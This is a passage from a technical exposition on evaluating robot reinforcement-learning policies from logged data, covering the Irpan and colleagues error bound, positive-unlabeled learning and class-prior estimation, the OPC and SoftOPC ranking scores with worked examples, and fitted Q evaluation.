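With T = 20 and c = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, even if the policy never makes a mistake. The true rate could be almost anything. If every step carries a 5% risk of ruining the episode, a perfect policy succeeds about 36% of the time. If the risk comes only from lifting blocks by one corner, a policy that never does so can succeed every time.

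The theorem that Irpan and colleagues published allows for chance, but only if c is far smaller than 1/T. Reviewers of the submitted version had described the method as restricted to deterministic systems, and one saw no simple way to extend it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound might be improved when c is above zero. One improvement is to replace c with the average of the cₜ, the risks that the policy actually runs. That would distinguish the two policies in the last example, but someone would have to estimate those risks for every policy.

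A more thorough change is to stop dividing actions into feasible and catastrophic, and to measure how much each one reduces the chance of success. Ross and colleagues use an identity in one of their proofs that does this for costs. Rewritten for success rates, with π* as the optimal policy, it becomes

R(π*) − R(π) = Σₜ E[V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

V*(sₜ) is the chance of success if π* takes over in state sₜ, and Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the chance if π* takes over after the policy takes action aₜ. The average is over the states and actions that the policy produces. In a deterministic task, V* − Q* is 1 for a catastrophic action in a feasible state and 0 for a feasible action, so the two ways of counting give the same result.

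Theorem 1 and the identity give different results in the noisy three-choice tree, where each intended turn on the successful path happens 80% of the time. The policy that always aims the wrong way has ε = 0 and c = 0.8, so Theorem 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, which is useless. The identity gives average losses in success probability of 0.384, 0.096 and 0.024 for the policy's three choices. These add up to 0.504, exactly the difference between the optimal policy's success rate of 0.512 and this policy's 0.008. But the identity requires the true value of Q* for every action the policy takes, whereas ε requires only a yes-or-no label.

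## Estimating the error when no action is labelled catastrophic

To use Theorem 1, an engineer needs a value for ε, which means estimating how often a Q-function misclassifies catastrophic pairs as feasible. In the log used for this estimate, pairs from successful episodes are known to be feasible, but the rest could be feasible or catastrophic.

### Positive and unlabelled examples

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *positive-unlabeled learning*, or PU learning. The data contain confirmed examples of one class, the positives, and unlabelled examples that may belong to either class. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Here the feasible pairs are the positives, and a successful episode confirms that a pair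 is feasible, just as a diagnosis confirms that a patient has a disease.

Suppose a classifier accepts some pairs as feasible and rejects the rest. Let p be the *class prior*, the share of all pairs that are feasible. The accepted pairs are a mixture of the two classes:

P(accept) = p · P(accept | feasible) + (1 − p) · P(accept | catastrophic).

The last product is the share of all pairs that are catastrophic and accepted anyway. Call it the false-positive mass, F. Rearranging gives

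F = P(accept) − p · P(accept | feasible).

No term on the right-hand side requires a catastrophic example. The whole log gives P(accept), and the labelled pairs give P(accept | feasible) if they are a representative sample of the feasible pairs. The remaining term, p, still has to be estimated.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) trains classifiers using a more general form of this identity, with a numerical penalty in place of yes-or-no acceptance. Irpan and colleagues apply the identity to a Q-function, which accepts a pair when Q(s, a) exceeds a threshold b, and equate ε with F. They ignore the opposite error, rejecting a feasible pair, because a feasible action still leaves a chance of success. Equating ε with F also assumes that errors on logged pairs can stand in for errors in the policy's own actions, which is a separate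 problem.

### One hundred logged pairs

Suppose a log contains 100 pairs, 40 of them labelled. The threshold accepts 36 of the labelled pairs and 20 of the 60 unlabelled ones. So P(accept) is 0.56, the acceptance rate among labelled pairs is 36/40 = 0.9, and the estimate of F is 0.56 − 0.9p.

| Assumed prior p | Feasible pairs | Feasible pairs accepted, at a rate of 0.9 | All pairs accepted | Estimate of F |
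|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 36 | 56 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 54 | 56 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 56 | −0.34 |

The same log and Q-function give an error of 20%, 2% or an impossible negative number, depending on p. We know from the log that at least 40 pairs are feasible, so p must be at least 0.4. If labelled pairs are typical of feasible ones, p can be at most 0.56/0.9, or about 0.62, because a larger p would make F negative.

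That range is far too wide for a safety bound. Guaranteeing 90% success on a 20-step task requires ε + c to be at most 0.005. An error of 0.0056 in p, the share of feasible pairs, changes the estimate by 0.005, so the engineer would have to know p to within about half a percentage point.

### The argument for a prior of 1

Irpan and colleagues set the prior p to 1 in all their main experiments, even though their logs contain many failures. The definition of ε covers only situations that the policy reaches without a mistake. They treat these as the situations an optimal policy would meet, since an optimal policy makes no mistakes. An optimal policy also takes only feasible actions, so they conclude that p should be 1 in every task.

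They also have a practical reason. For each Q-function, they choose the threshold that gives the lowest estimate of F. In the example, accepting one more unlabelled pair always raises the estimate by 0.01, and accepting one more labelled pair changes it by 0.01 − p/40. If p is 0.3, that change is an increase of 0.0025, so the estimate is lowest when no pairs are accepted, and it is then 0 for every Q-function, good or bad.

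This happens whenever p is smaller than the labelled share of the log. If all episodes have the same length, that share equals the behaviour policy's success rate. A single prior p that works for any log must therefore be at least as large as the highest success rate any policy can achieve. If an optimal policy always succeeds, p must be 1.

Irpan and colleagues also tried priors p from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, on two versions of their binary tree, one with a single successful leaf and one with a single failed leaf. The true share of feasible pairs therefore differed greatly between the two trees. In both, the ranking of policies agreed best with their real success rates at p = 1.

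These are good reasons to use 1 in a score that only has to rank policies, but they do not show that 1 is the log's class prior. All three quantities in the identity have to describe the same collection of pairs. If the collection is the pairs an optimal policy would produce, F is 0 for every Q-function, since there are no catastrophic pairs to accept. If the collection is the log, p has to be the log's share of feasible pairs. Setting p to 1 while measuring acceptance rates in a log full of failures takes p from the first collection and the acceptance rates from the second.

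The argument from mistake-free paths has another gap, because a policy that has made no mistake so far can still make one now. The probability that it does is ε, which would be zero if every relevant pair were feasible.

### An estimate that is never positive

With p = 1, the estimate is the acceptance rate among all pairs minus the acceptance rate among labelled pairs. A threshold below every score accepts every pair, so the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. The lowest estimate over all thresholds is therefore 0 or less, however dangerous the policy is.

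Changing the prior would not solve this, because a threshold above every score accepts nothing and gives an estimate of 0 for any p. If the evaluator picks the threshold with the lowest estimate, the result cannot be positive.

If we put −0.34 into Theorem 1, with T = 20 and no transition risk, the lower bound on the policy's success rate is 1 − 20 × (−0.34) = 7.8, which is impossible for a probability. Irpan and colleagues propose estimating the error and then using Theorem 1 to get a lower bound on success, but with their choice of prior and threshold, the calculation cannot produce a meaningful bound. They instead use the estimate with its sign reversed as a score for comparing policies.

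Negative estimates are a familiar nuisance in PU learning, even when the prior is right. Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled images and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The network was flexible enough to push the estimate of its own error below zero on the training data, while its error on new images grew. Their remedy is to replace a negative estimate of the false-positive term with zero:

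F₊ = max{0, P(accept) − p · P(accept | feasible)}.

For a fixed classifier and the correct prior, this correction can only raise the estimate. If the true error is above zero, the resulting bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. In the digit experiment, the corrected method ended with the lowest error on new images. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) starts from the same correction to handle data in which one class is rare.

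The correction biases the estimate upward, which is the safe direction for an upper bound on failure, but it cannot fix a wrong prior. In the example with p = 1, it changes the estimate from −0.34 to 0, which would mean that a Q-function that accepted a third of the unlabelled pairs made no errors. The negative estimate is more useful because it at least shows that an assumption has failed.

### Estimating the class prior

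The next option is to estimate p from the log, but the log alone does not determine it. As Bekker and Davis explain, labels may be scarce because few examples are positive, or because many are positive but few of those are labelled. The 100-pair log would contain 40 labelled pairs if 40 pairs were feasible and all were labelled, or if 60 were feasible and two-thirds of them were labelled.

Estimators resolve this with an extra assumption about the classes, commonly that some recognisable region, called an *anchor set*, contains only positives. If positives are labelled at random, the labelled share in that region equals the labelled share of all positives. For example, if two-thirds of the pairs in the region are labelled, then the 40 labelled pairs are two-thirds of all feasible pairs, so there are 60 feasible pairs and p is 0.6.

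*Best-Bin Estimation* uses a classifier's scores to look for such a region. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes the method, which adapts easily to a single log. At each threshold, divide the acceptance rate among all pairs by the acceptance rate among labelled pairs. By the identity, and again if labels are random, this ratio equals

p + F / P(accept | feasible).

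The ratio is never below p, and it equals p at any threshold that accepts some feasible pairs and no catastrophic ones. The estimate of p is the smallest ratio found. At the threshold in the example, the ratio is 0.62.

If no threshold excludes all the catastrophic pairs, the estimate of p is too high, which makes the estimate of F too low. Several older estimators also tend to overestimate p. Bekker and Davis describe one that scales the distribution of the positives until it matches the distribution of all the data as closely as possible, and they note that it overestimates p when the classes overlap. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a later correction, which penalises any prior that would require more positives in some region than there are examples. Some overlap is hard to avoid with camera images, because a firm grip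 and a grip that is about to slip may look the same.

An error in the prior can do little harm in training and still invalidate a bound. Kiryo and colleagues trained classifiers with priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. Priors that were too low hurt more than priors that were too high, and on some datasets 1.1 times the true value worked best. If the true prior in the 100-pair example is 0.5, F is 0.11. Using a prior of 0.6, which is 20% too high, lowers the estimate to 0.02, which misses most of the error.

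Recent research still needs assumptions. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) takes the prior as known and refers readers who do not know it to existing estimators. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) notes that some methods only afterwards add the condition that makes the prior identifiable, to guarantee that their estimate is well defined.

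*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) works with two unlabelled datasets that contain the classes in different proportions. The method assumes that each class has the same distribution in both datasets. Logs from a weak and a strong behaviour policy violate this assumption, because the two policies reach different feasible situations and make different mistakes.

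### Why successful episodes give a biased sample

Even a correct prior is not enough, because the acceptance rate among feasible pairs is estimated from the labelled ones. This is valid if every feasible pair is equally likely to be labelled, a condition that Bekker and Davis call *selected completely at random* (SCAR). SCAR often holds when the positive examples are drawn separately and at random. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) test it statistically by comparing the data with artificial labels that satisfy the condition.

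Even without a test, we have strong reason to expect the condition to fail for robot logs. A feasible pair is labelled only if the behaviour policy later succeeds. The pair's probability of being labelled, which Bekker and Davis call the *propensity score*, is therefore the behaviour policy's probability of success after that action. This probability is usually low at the start of an episode and high just before the end.

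We can calculate the effect exactly in the three-choice tree whose only successful leaf is left-left-left. Suppose a policy that turns at random produces eight episodes from the root, one for each leaf. These episodes contain 24 pairs, of which 7 are feasible but only 3 are labelled.

| Feasible choice | Times in the log | Times labelled | Chance of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First left turn | 4 | 1 | 25% |
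| Second left turn | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Third left turn | 1 | 1 | 100% |

First turns make up four-sevenths of the feasible pairs but only a third of the labelled ones.

Now take a Q-function that gives each pair the random policy's true chance of success. The three feasible choices score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and every catastrophic pair scores 0. A threshold of 0.3 accepts the second and third left turns and nothing else, so F is 0. The acceptance rate is 3/24 among all pairs, 2/3 among labelled pairs and 3/7 among feasible pairs. With the correct prior of 7/24, the estimate of F is

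3/24 − (7/24) × (2/3) ≈ −0.07.

The estimate is seven percentage points too low even though the prior is exactly right. If the Q-function had been wrong on 5% of the pairs, a bias this large would have hidden all of those errors.

The direction of the bias follows from Bekker and Davis's formula for the labelled distribution, in which each positive appears in proportion to its propensity score. The estimate differs from F by

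−p · Cov(e, A) / c̄,

where e is a feasible pair's chance of a label, c̄ is the average of e over feasible pairs, A is 1 if the Q-function accepts the pair and 0 otherwise, and the covariance is over feasible pairs. If pairs with a better chance of a label are also more likely to be accepted, the estimate is too low.

That is the likely case, because a Q-function is trained to score pairs higher when success is more probable. Late pairs probably scored higher still for the grasping robot of Kalashnikov and colleagues, because its training reward subtracted a little for every remaining step. Error in this direction is dangerous because it can make the limit on failure too low.

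Irpan and colleagues warn that the estimate may also have the opposite bias and be too pessimistic when feasible actions in the log are unlabelled. Suppose the old policy always dropped glass bottles, and the new Q-function correctly gives a high score to a good grip on a bottle. None of those grips has a label, so the calculation counts the extra acceptances as errors. A log from a weak policy may contain both biases, and the evaluator cannot tell from the estimate which is larger.

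If the propensity scores were known, the evaluator could correct the bias by counting each labelled pair 1/e times. In the tree, the accepted second turn counts twice and the accepted third turn once, which makes 3 accepted feasible pairs out of 24. This accounts for all 3 accepted pairs, so the estimate of F is 0, the correct value. The evaluator doesn't need the prior for this correction, but does need the behaviour policy's probability of success after every labelled pair. The correction also fails for feasible pairs after which that policy never succeeds, because those pairs are never labelled.

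Weighting also needs a record of everything that affects the chance of a label. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) distinguishes labelling that depends only on the recorded attributes from labelling that also depends on something else. The grasping robot's state left out the number of steps remaining, so weights based on that state would be wrong for early and late grasps that look alike.

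### Counting every accepted unlabelled pair

An upper limit on F requires neither a prior nor random labelling. Every catastrophic pair in the log is unlabelled, since a successful episode cannot contain one. The accepted catastrophic pairs therefore cannot outnumber the accepted unlabelled pairs:

F ≤ (accepted unlabelled pairs) / (all pairs) = 20/100 = 0.20.

The count is conservative because it includes every doubtful pair as a mistake. Its only assumption is that the labels are correct. If a faulty sensor recorded a success when the gripper was empty, some catastrophic pairs would have labels and would not be counted.

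The result is the same as the estimate with p = 0.4, which amounts to assuming that every unlabelled pair is catastrophic. Bekker and Davis call the corresponding assumption in PU learning the most naive one and leave it out of the rest of their survey because it is obviously false. It is a poor basis for training a classifier, but here it can only make the estimate too high, which is safe for an upper bound. In the tree, it gives a limit of 1/24, or about 0.04, when the true value is 0.

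Best-Bin Estimation can give the same number. If some threshold accepts only labelled pairs, the smallest ratio equals the labelled share of the log. Such a threshold is likely to exist in a robot log, because the highest scores tend to go to actions taken when success is almost certain. In the 100-pair example, the estimated prior would then be 0.4 and the estimate of F would be 0.20.

The evaluator has to fix the threshold before looking at the data. Otherwise, they can always raise it until no unlabelled pair passes and the count falls to 0. That count would be correct for those pairs but uninformative about the policy, which takes its highest-scoring action even when that score is below the threshold.

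The count describes only the pairs in the log, so a limit for future episodes collected in the same way needs a margin for sampling error. Pairs from one episode are not independent, so it is safer to treat each episode's share of accepted unlabelled pairs as a single observation. With 4,000 episodes, the size of the real-world log that Irpan and colleagues used, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.02 at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would take about 60,000 episodes.

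The larger difficulty is that failed episodes contain many sound actions. In that log, 60% of the episodes failed. If they contributed 60% of the pairs, the threshold would have to reject all but one in 120 of those pairs to bring the count down to 0.005. But a failed grasp often begins like a successful one, with the gripper moving towards an object, so a threshold strict enough to reject those early moves would also reject most early moves in successful episodes. The cautious count is still a valid limit, but it is unlikely to be small unless the behaviour policy rarely failed.

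### Time-outs mistaken for failures

Some of the doubtful pairs come from episodes that ran out of time. Modern robot policies often drop an object and try again, and a time limit can interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed. The log records such an episode the same way as one where the object rolled out of reach. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover the information in timed-out episodes.

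Their method gives each state a value between −1, meaning the goal is reached, and 1, meaning it is out of reach. "Liveness" is a term from control theory for whether a system can ever reach a target. Let l(s) be −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and s′ as the next state, the value satisfies

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}.

A state k steps before the goal then has value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, as in their two simulated tasks, this is about −0.41 at 50 steps from the goal and about 0.01 at 100 steps.

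The calculation first finds values for the states in successful episodes. It then replaces l(s) with those values and repeats on the whole log. If a state in a timed-out episode matches one from a successful episode, it takes on the better value, and the values of earlier states in its episode improve as well. Camera images never match exactly, so in practice a neural network assigns similar values to similar images.

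Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot tasks, putting a bowl on a plate and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and on a real robot arm that a person operated to fold a cloth. They trained on 200 episodes for each simulated task and 150 for the cloth, half of which had timed out. Their success metric is the share of frames in the final stretch of successful episodes where the predicted number of steps to the goal is less than the length of the stretch. Their failure metric is the share of frames in timed-out episodes where this number exceeds a typical task length.

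| Task | Success metric, both stages | Success metric, first stage's target only | Failure metric, both stages | Failure metric, first stage's target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 98.0% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 97.7% |
| Nut on peg | 72.8% | 62.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Folding a cloth | 64.3% | 30.4% | 92.3% | 97.1% |

Borrowing values from successful episodes improved the success metric in all three tasks and more than doubled it for the cloth task. A standard method that learns directly from each episode's total reward scored even lower on that metric (70.1%, 56.3% and 20.0%), but scored best on the failure metric in every task.

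The lower failure metric matters more here. With both stages, the method judged 7.6% of frames in timed-out bowl episodes to be within reach of the goal, up from 2.3%. Some of those judgements may be right, since the policy might have succeeded with more time. Others may be mistakes about states that only look promising. Such mistakes are a danger in the nut task, where the policy could not recover a dropped nut, but the images before a drop could look much like those from a success.

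The method also addresses a somewhat different problem. Its data come from the policy under evaluation, so it does not evaluate a new policy from another policy's log. It also estimates whether the robot would eventually succeed, whereas under Definition 1 an action that leaves too little time is catastrophic. The correction makes sense when the deadline was set only to make data collection convenient, but if the robot will face the same deadline in use, a time-out is a real failure.

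An evaluator could lower the limit on F by using such values to remove promising pairs from the cautious count. But each catastrophic pair removed by mistake would make the limit too low. Wang and colleagues say that their values can be biased towards optimism or pessimism depending on the dataset, and that they do not yet know how to characterise this bias. Without a limit on the error in the values, the evaluator has to keep the timed-out pairs in the count.

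## The OPC and SoftOPC scores and how well they ranked policies

Although the error estimate is no use in Theorem 1, it still varies from one Q-function to another, so Irpan and colleagues use it to rank policies. With its sign reversed, it becomes the off-policy classification score, or OPC. For a threshold b and a prior p,

OPC(Q) = p · (share of labelled pairs with Q(s, a) > b) − (share of all pairs with Q(s, a) > b).

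The evaluator uses whichever b gives each Q-function its highest score. A variant called SoftOPC has no threshold and averages the raw values:

SoftOPC(Q) = p · (mean Q over labelled pairs) − (mean Q over all pairs).

A higher score is meant to indicate a better policy. SoftOPC averages within each episode first, so a long failure counts no more than a short success, while OPC counts every pair equally.

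### Computing the scores

Suppose a log contains six equally weighted pairs. The three labelled pairs have Q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the three unlabelled pairs have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With p = 1, SoftOPC is the mean Q-value of the labelled pairs minus the mean of all six, or 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15.

OPC requires a search for the best threshold. The evaluator sorts the pairs by Q-value and starts with b below all of them, where every pair passes and OPC is p − 1. Raising b past a pair removes that pair from the accepted set. If the log has N pairs, of which N⁺ are labelled, the formula gives the change each time:

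- passing an unlabelled pair adds 1/N;
- passing a labelled pair adds 1/N − p/N⁺, which is negative at p = 1 unless every pair is labelled.

| Q-value just passed | Labelled? | Change | OPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0 |
| 0.2 | no | +1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.3 | no | +1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | yes | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.7 | no | +1/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | yes | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | yes | −1/6 | 0 |

The highest value is 1/3, so the OPC is 1/3. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows like N log N. The threshold has to pass pairs with equal Q-values together, because it can't separate them.

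The pseudocode in Irpan and colleagues' appendix gets this update wrong. As the threshold rises, it subtracts 1/N for an unlabelled pair and adds p/N⁺ for a labelled one. On the six pairs it returns 1/2. It would also return 1/2 for a Q-function that put all three labelled pairs above the unlabelled ones, and 1 for a Q-function that put them all below. The correct scores for those two Q-functions are 1/2 and 0. The text beside the pseudocode correctly gives each accepted pair's contribution (−1/N if unlabelled, p/N⁺ − 1/N if labelled), which has to be subtracted when b rises past that pair. The conference version of the paper gives the correct formula and no pseudocode. The experiments presumably used a correct program, since the published correlations between OPC and success are positive, but the formula is a safer starting point for a new implementation.

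### A measure of separation

With p = 1, both scores have a simpler form. Let u be the unlabelled share of the log, and let A_L and A_U be the acceptance rates of labelled and unlabelled pairs. The acceptance rate of all pairs is (1 − u)A_L + uA_U, so

OPC = A_L − (1 − u)A_L − uA_U = u(A_L − A_U).

By the same algebra, SoftOPC equals u times the difference between the two mean Q-values. In the example, OPC is ½ × (2/3 − 0) = 1/3 and SoftOPC is ½ × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15.

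Both scores therefore measure how well a Q-function separates pairs in successful episodes from pairs in failed ones. Their size also depends on the log, so only scores from the same log are comparable. For example, OPC cannot exceed u, so the highest possible score is 0.6 if 40% of the pairs come from successes and 0.99 if 1% do.

Separating successful episodes from failed ones is also different from separating feasible actions from catastrophic ones. In the earlier example of dropped glass bottles, a Q-function that gave every grip on a bottle a low value would rank above one that gave the good grips high values.

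Another problem is that the scores compare state-action pairs from different states, while a policy only compares actions within one state. Suppose the log for the three-choice tree where only left-left-left succeeds has one episode for each of the eight leaves. One Q-function gives 0.1 to each left turn on the successful path, 0.05 to each wrong turn off it, and 0.9 to everything in states where success is already impossible. Its policy succeeds every time from the root, but its OPC is 7/24, or 0.29. Another Q-function gives 0.5 to both turns in the three states on the path and 0 elsewhere, plus a tiny bonus for turning right. Its policy always fails, but its OPC is 10/24, or 0.42.

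Training makes such perverse Q-functions less likely because it makes each score depend on the scores in the next state. But the formula alone does not guarantee that a better policy gets a higher score, so the case for OPC depends on experiments.

### Baselines and results

For each task, Irpan and colleagues scored many Q-functions on one log and ran each one's argmax policy to find its true success rate. They reported two measures of how well the scores matched the success rates. R² is the share of the variation in success rates that a linear fit on the scores accounts for. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the scores put the policies in the right order and −1 if they reverse it.

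They compared their scores with three older ones that also need only a Q-function and a log:

- The *temporal-difference error* is the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the best Q-value in the next state. It is the usual training loss.
- The *sum of advantages* adds up, along each logged episode, the Q-value of the logged action minus that of the action the policy prefers. In theory it estimates how much worse the policy is than the behaviour policy, so a lower sum should mean a better policy.
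- The *Monte Carlo corrected error* is like the temporal-difference error, but its target uses all the later rewards in the episode, corrected by the advantages.

Each cell below gives R² and then the rank correlation.

| Task | OPC | SoftOPC | Temporal-difference error | Sum of advantages | Monte Carlo corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 0.21, 0.50 | 0.19, 0.51 | 0.02, −0.15 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.06, −0.26 |
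| Pong | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.75 | 0.05, −0.18 | 0.09, −0.32 | 0.04, −0.36 |
| Simulated grasping, training objects | 0.49, 0.86 | 0.55, 0.76 | 0.02, −0.37 | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.00, 0.33 |
| Simulated grasping, test objects | 0.35, 0.66 | 0.48, 0.77 | 0.10, −0.51 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.06, −0.44 |
| Real grasping | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.48 | 0.12, 0.50 | 0.01, −0.15 |

Two baselines, the temporal-difference error and the sum of advantages, should correlate negatively with success. On the real robot, though, the temporal-difference error correlated positively, meaning that models with larger errors tended to grasp better. The sum of advantages correlated negatively in Pong but positively in all three grasping tests. An engineer who did not already know the success rates could not have told whether higher or lower scores on these baselines indicated a better policy.

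### Trees, Pong and added noise

The tree was six choices deep and had one successful leaf. The 1,000 Q-functions assigned random values between 0 and 1, and the log contained 1,000 episodes from a policy that chose branches at random. Rank correlations of about 0.5 are modest, but each Q-function's values in one state were unrelated to its values in another.

Pong, an early video game of table tennis, came closer to the intended use because the input was an image and the Q-functions were learned. Irpan and colleagues stopped each game after the first point, so it had only two possible outcomes. They tested 175 versions of networks trained with different settings and played 3,000 episodes with each to measure its true performance. The log contained 1,140 episodes, 30 from each of 38 partly trained networks.

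OPC had the higher R² in Pong, probably because the networks' Q-values differed in scale. Some networks were trained with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, which shrinks the value of distant rewards, and SoftOPC was worse at separating good and bad versions of these networks. Halving every Q-value leaves the policy and OPC unchanged but halves SoftOPC. Irpan and colleagues confirmed the effect in the tree by drawing the scores of the kth Q-function from the range 0 to k. SoftOPC then ranked policies less well, while OPC was unaffected. When every Q-function used the range 0 to 1,000, SoftOPC was again slightly ahead. The grasping networks all produced values between 0 and 1, which suited SoftOPC.

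Noise made the scores less reliable. When Pong repeated the previous action 25% of the time, the rank correlation was 0.66 for OPC and 0.58 for SoftOPC. The tree suffered more:

| Chance of a random action in the tree | OPC rank correlation | SoftOPC rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Irpan and colleagues explain that the policy has less control over the outcome in a noisy environment. The scores still mostly did better than the baselines, which had almost no relation to success.

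The noisy tree also shows that the scores can track success without tracking ε, the per-step error. As in the noisy three-choice tree, if a random action can go either way, ε is zero for all 1,000 policies, so the correlation of 0.39 at the lowest noise level must come from other differences between them.

### Grasping in simulation

For the simulated robot, a hand-written policy with a 60% success rate and some random actions mixed in collected the training data. Irpan and colleagues trained one Q-function on 100,000 episodes and another on 900,000. They saved each repeatedly during training, which gave 452 policies from the small dataset and 391 from the large one. They ran each policy for 700 episodes on the five objects used in training and 700 on five new ones. The logs used for scoring held 50,000 episodes with the training objects and 10,000 with the new ones.

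On the dataset of 100,000 episodes, the Q-function overfitted and its success rate fluctuated during training. SoftOPC tracked these fluctuations, so it might help an engineer decide when to stop training. On the dataset of 900,000 episodes, the policy learned to grasp the training objects but did worse on new ones.

The sum of advantages beat OPC and SoftOPC on both R² and rank correlation for the new objects. For the training objects, it had the highest R², but OPC had the best rank correlation. The 843 policies are snapshots of only two training runs, and neighbouring snapshots behave alike, so they provide less evidence than 843 independent policies would.

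In another test, the hand-written policy acted at random 90% of the time, and only 1% of the logged grasps succeeded. On new objects, SoftOPC reached a rank correlation of 0.94 and OPC 0.88, both with an R² of 0.83. These figures are higher than with the ordinary log. The random log covered a wide range of states, which may matter more than a high success rate for a score based on separation.

### Fifteen real grasping models

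The test on real robots used 15 models with a wide range of ability. Seven had trained only in simulation. Some of these used randomised colours, textures and lighting to prepare for real camera images, while others used a network called RCAN that converts each image to a standard simulated appearance. The other eight had also trained on 2,000 to 5,000 real grasps. Seven robot arms made 714 attempts with each model, on objects that did not appear in the log. The 4,000 logged episodes came from two policies, which succeeded 28% and 51% of the time.

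SoftOPC reached an R² of 0.91 and a rank correlation of 0.94. (The rounded values in the appendix give a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.98.) Some of the individual results show where it went wrong:

| Model | SoftOPC | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, heavy randomisation | 0.040 | 34.9% |
| Simulation, no randomisation | 0.056 | 16.7% |
| RCAN with random parts of the policy network switched off in training | 0.112 | 51.0% |
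| RCAN | 0.113 | 65.7% |
| RCAN and 5,000 real grasps | 0.159 | 90.7% |
| RCAN and 3,000 real grasps | 0.166 | 88.3% |

The model with the lowest score succeeded about twice as often as the worst model. Two RCAN models with almost the same score differed in success rate by nearly 15 percentage points. But the success rate of the model with the highest score was only 2.4 percentage points below that of the best model.

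In the published values, the rank correlation between SoftOPC and performance is about 0.86 among the seven models trained only in simulation and 0.93 among the eight trained on real grasps. This suggests that SoftOPC did more than separate the two groups, although all eight models trained on real grasps outperformed all seven of the others. When Irpan and colleagues scored the models on episodes from only one of the two logging policies, the relationship remained clear, though slightly weaker with the poorer policy's data.

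Fifteen models on one task are a small sample, and a reviewer of the paper by Irpan and colleagues objected that the result depends on which Q-functions were compared. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still quotes the rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the temporal-difference error. That comparison understates the difference, because the 0.48 correlation is in the wrong direction.

### Fitted Q evaluation

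SoftOPC has no units, so a value of 0.159 does not correspond to any particular success rate. *Fitted Q evaluation* estimates the success rate itself from the same kind of log.

It trains a new Q-function for the policy being evaluated. At the last step of a logged episode, the training target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is the current Q-value of the next state and the action that the evaluated policy would take there. Repeated fitting carries information about success and failure back to earlier steps. The evaluator then averages the Q-values of the policy's first actions over the logged starting states. The method needs no behaviour-policy probabilities and never predicts an image, but it requires a separate training run for every policy, whereas OPC needs only one pass through the log.

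The estimate equals the success rate only if the discount factor is 1. With a factor of 0.99, a guaranteed success at step 20 counts as 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The method also assumes that the policy's input contains enough information to predict the outcome, and that the data cover the actions whose values the method uses.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robot policies that act on camera images. A large pretrained vision network processed the images, and another model labeled each logged episode as a success or failure based on its final image. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, these labels matched the simulator's 97.4% of the time. Each group of ten tasks had 750 logged episodes, 500 from human demonstrations and 250 from partly trained policies.

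On the tasks with the longest time limit, 520 steps, the estimate of return was off by 5.63%. The best evaluator that ran the policy in a learned video model was off by 54.4%, because its prediction errors built up over the episode. Deng and colleagues report that their estimate also had smaller errors than those of the video models on a real robot arm. They argue that an estimate of return can help decide whether a policy meets a minimum standard, which a ranking score cannot do. They describe the method of Irpan and colleagues as a ranking metric.

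An error of 5.63% is impressive for such long tasks but large for a safety limit. Because it is an absolute error, it doesn't show whether the estimate of success was too high or too low. If it was too high, a policy that fails 10% of the time could appear to fail only half as often.

In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) were more doubtful. They considered estimates from logged data too imprecise to decide which policy to deploy, and used fitted Q evaluation only to guide a limited number of real trials. Their method treats the estimate and each trial as noisy observations of the policy's value. If the estimate is typically off by 0.2, its variance is 0.04. A single trial with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.25, so the estimate is about as informative as six trials.

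The method also assumes that policies which choose similar actions in the logged states have similar values, so a trial of one policy improves the estimates for others. It repeatedly tries the policy with the best combination of high estimated value and high uncertainty. Konyushkova and colleagues tested it on nine control tasks, four simulated manipulation tasks and three Atari games, with up to 256 candidate policies per task. They measured *regret*, the difference in value between the best policy and the one selected. After a few trials, their method had lower regret than choosing by fitted Q evaluation alone or by trials alone.

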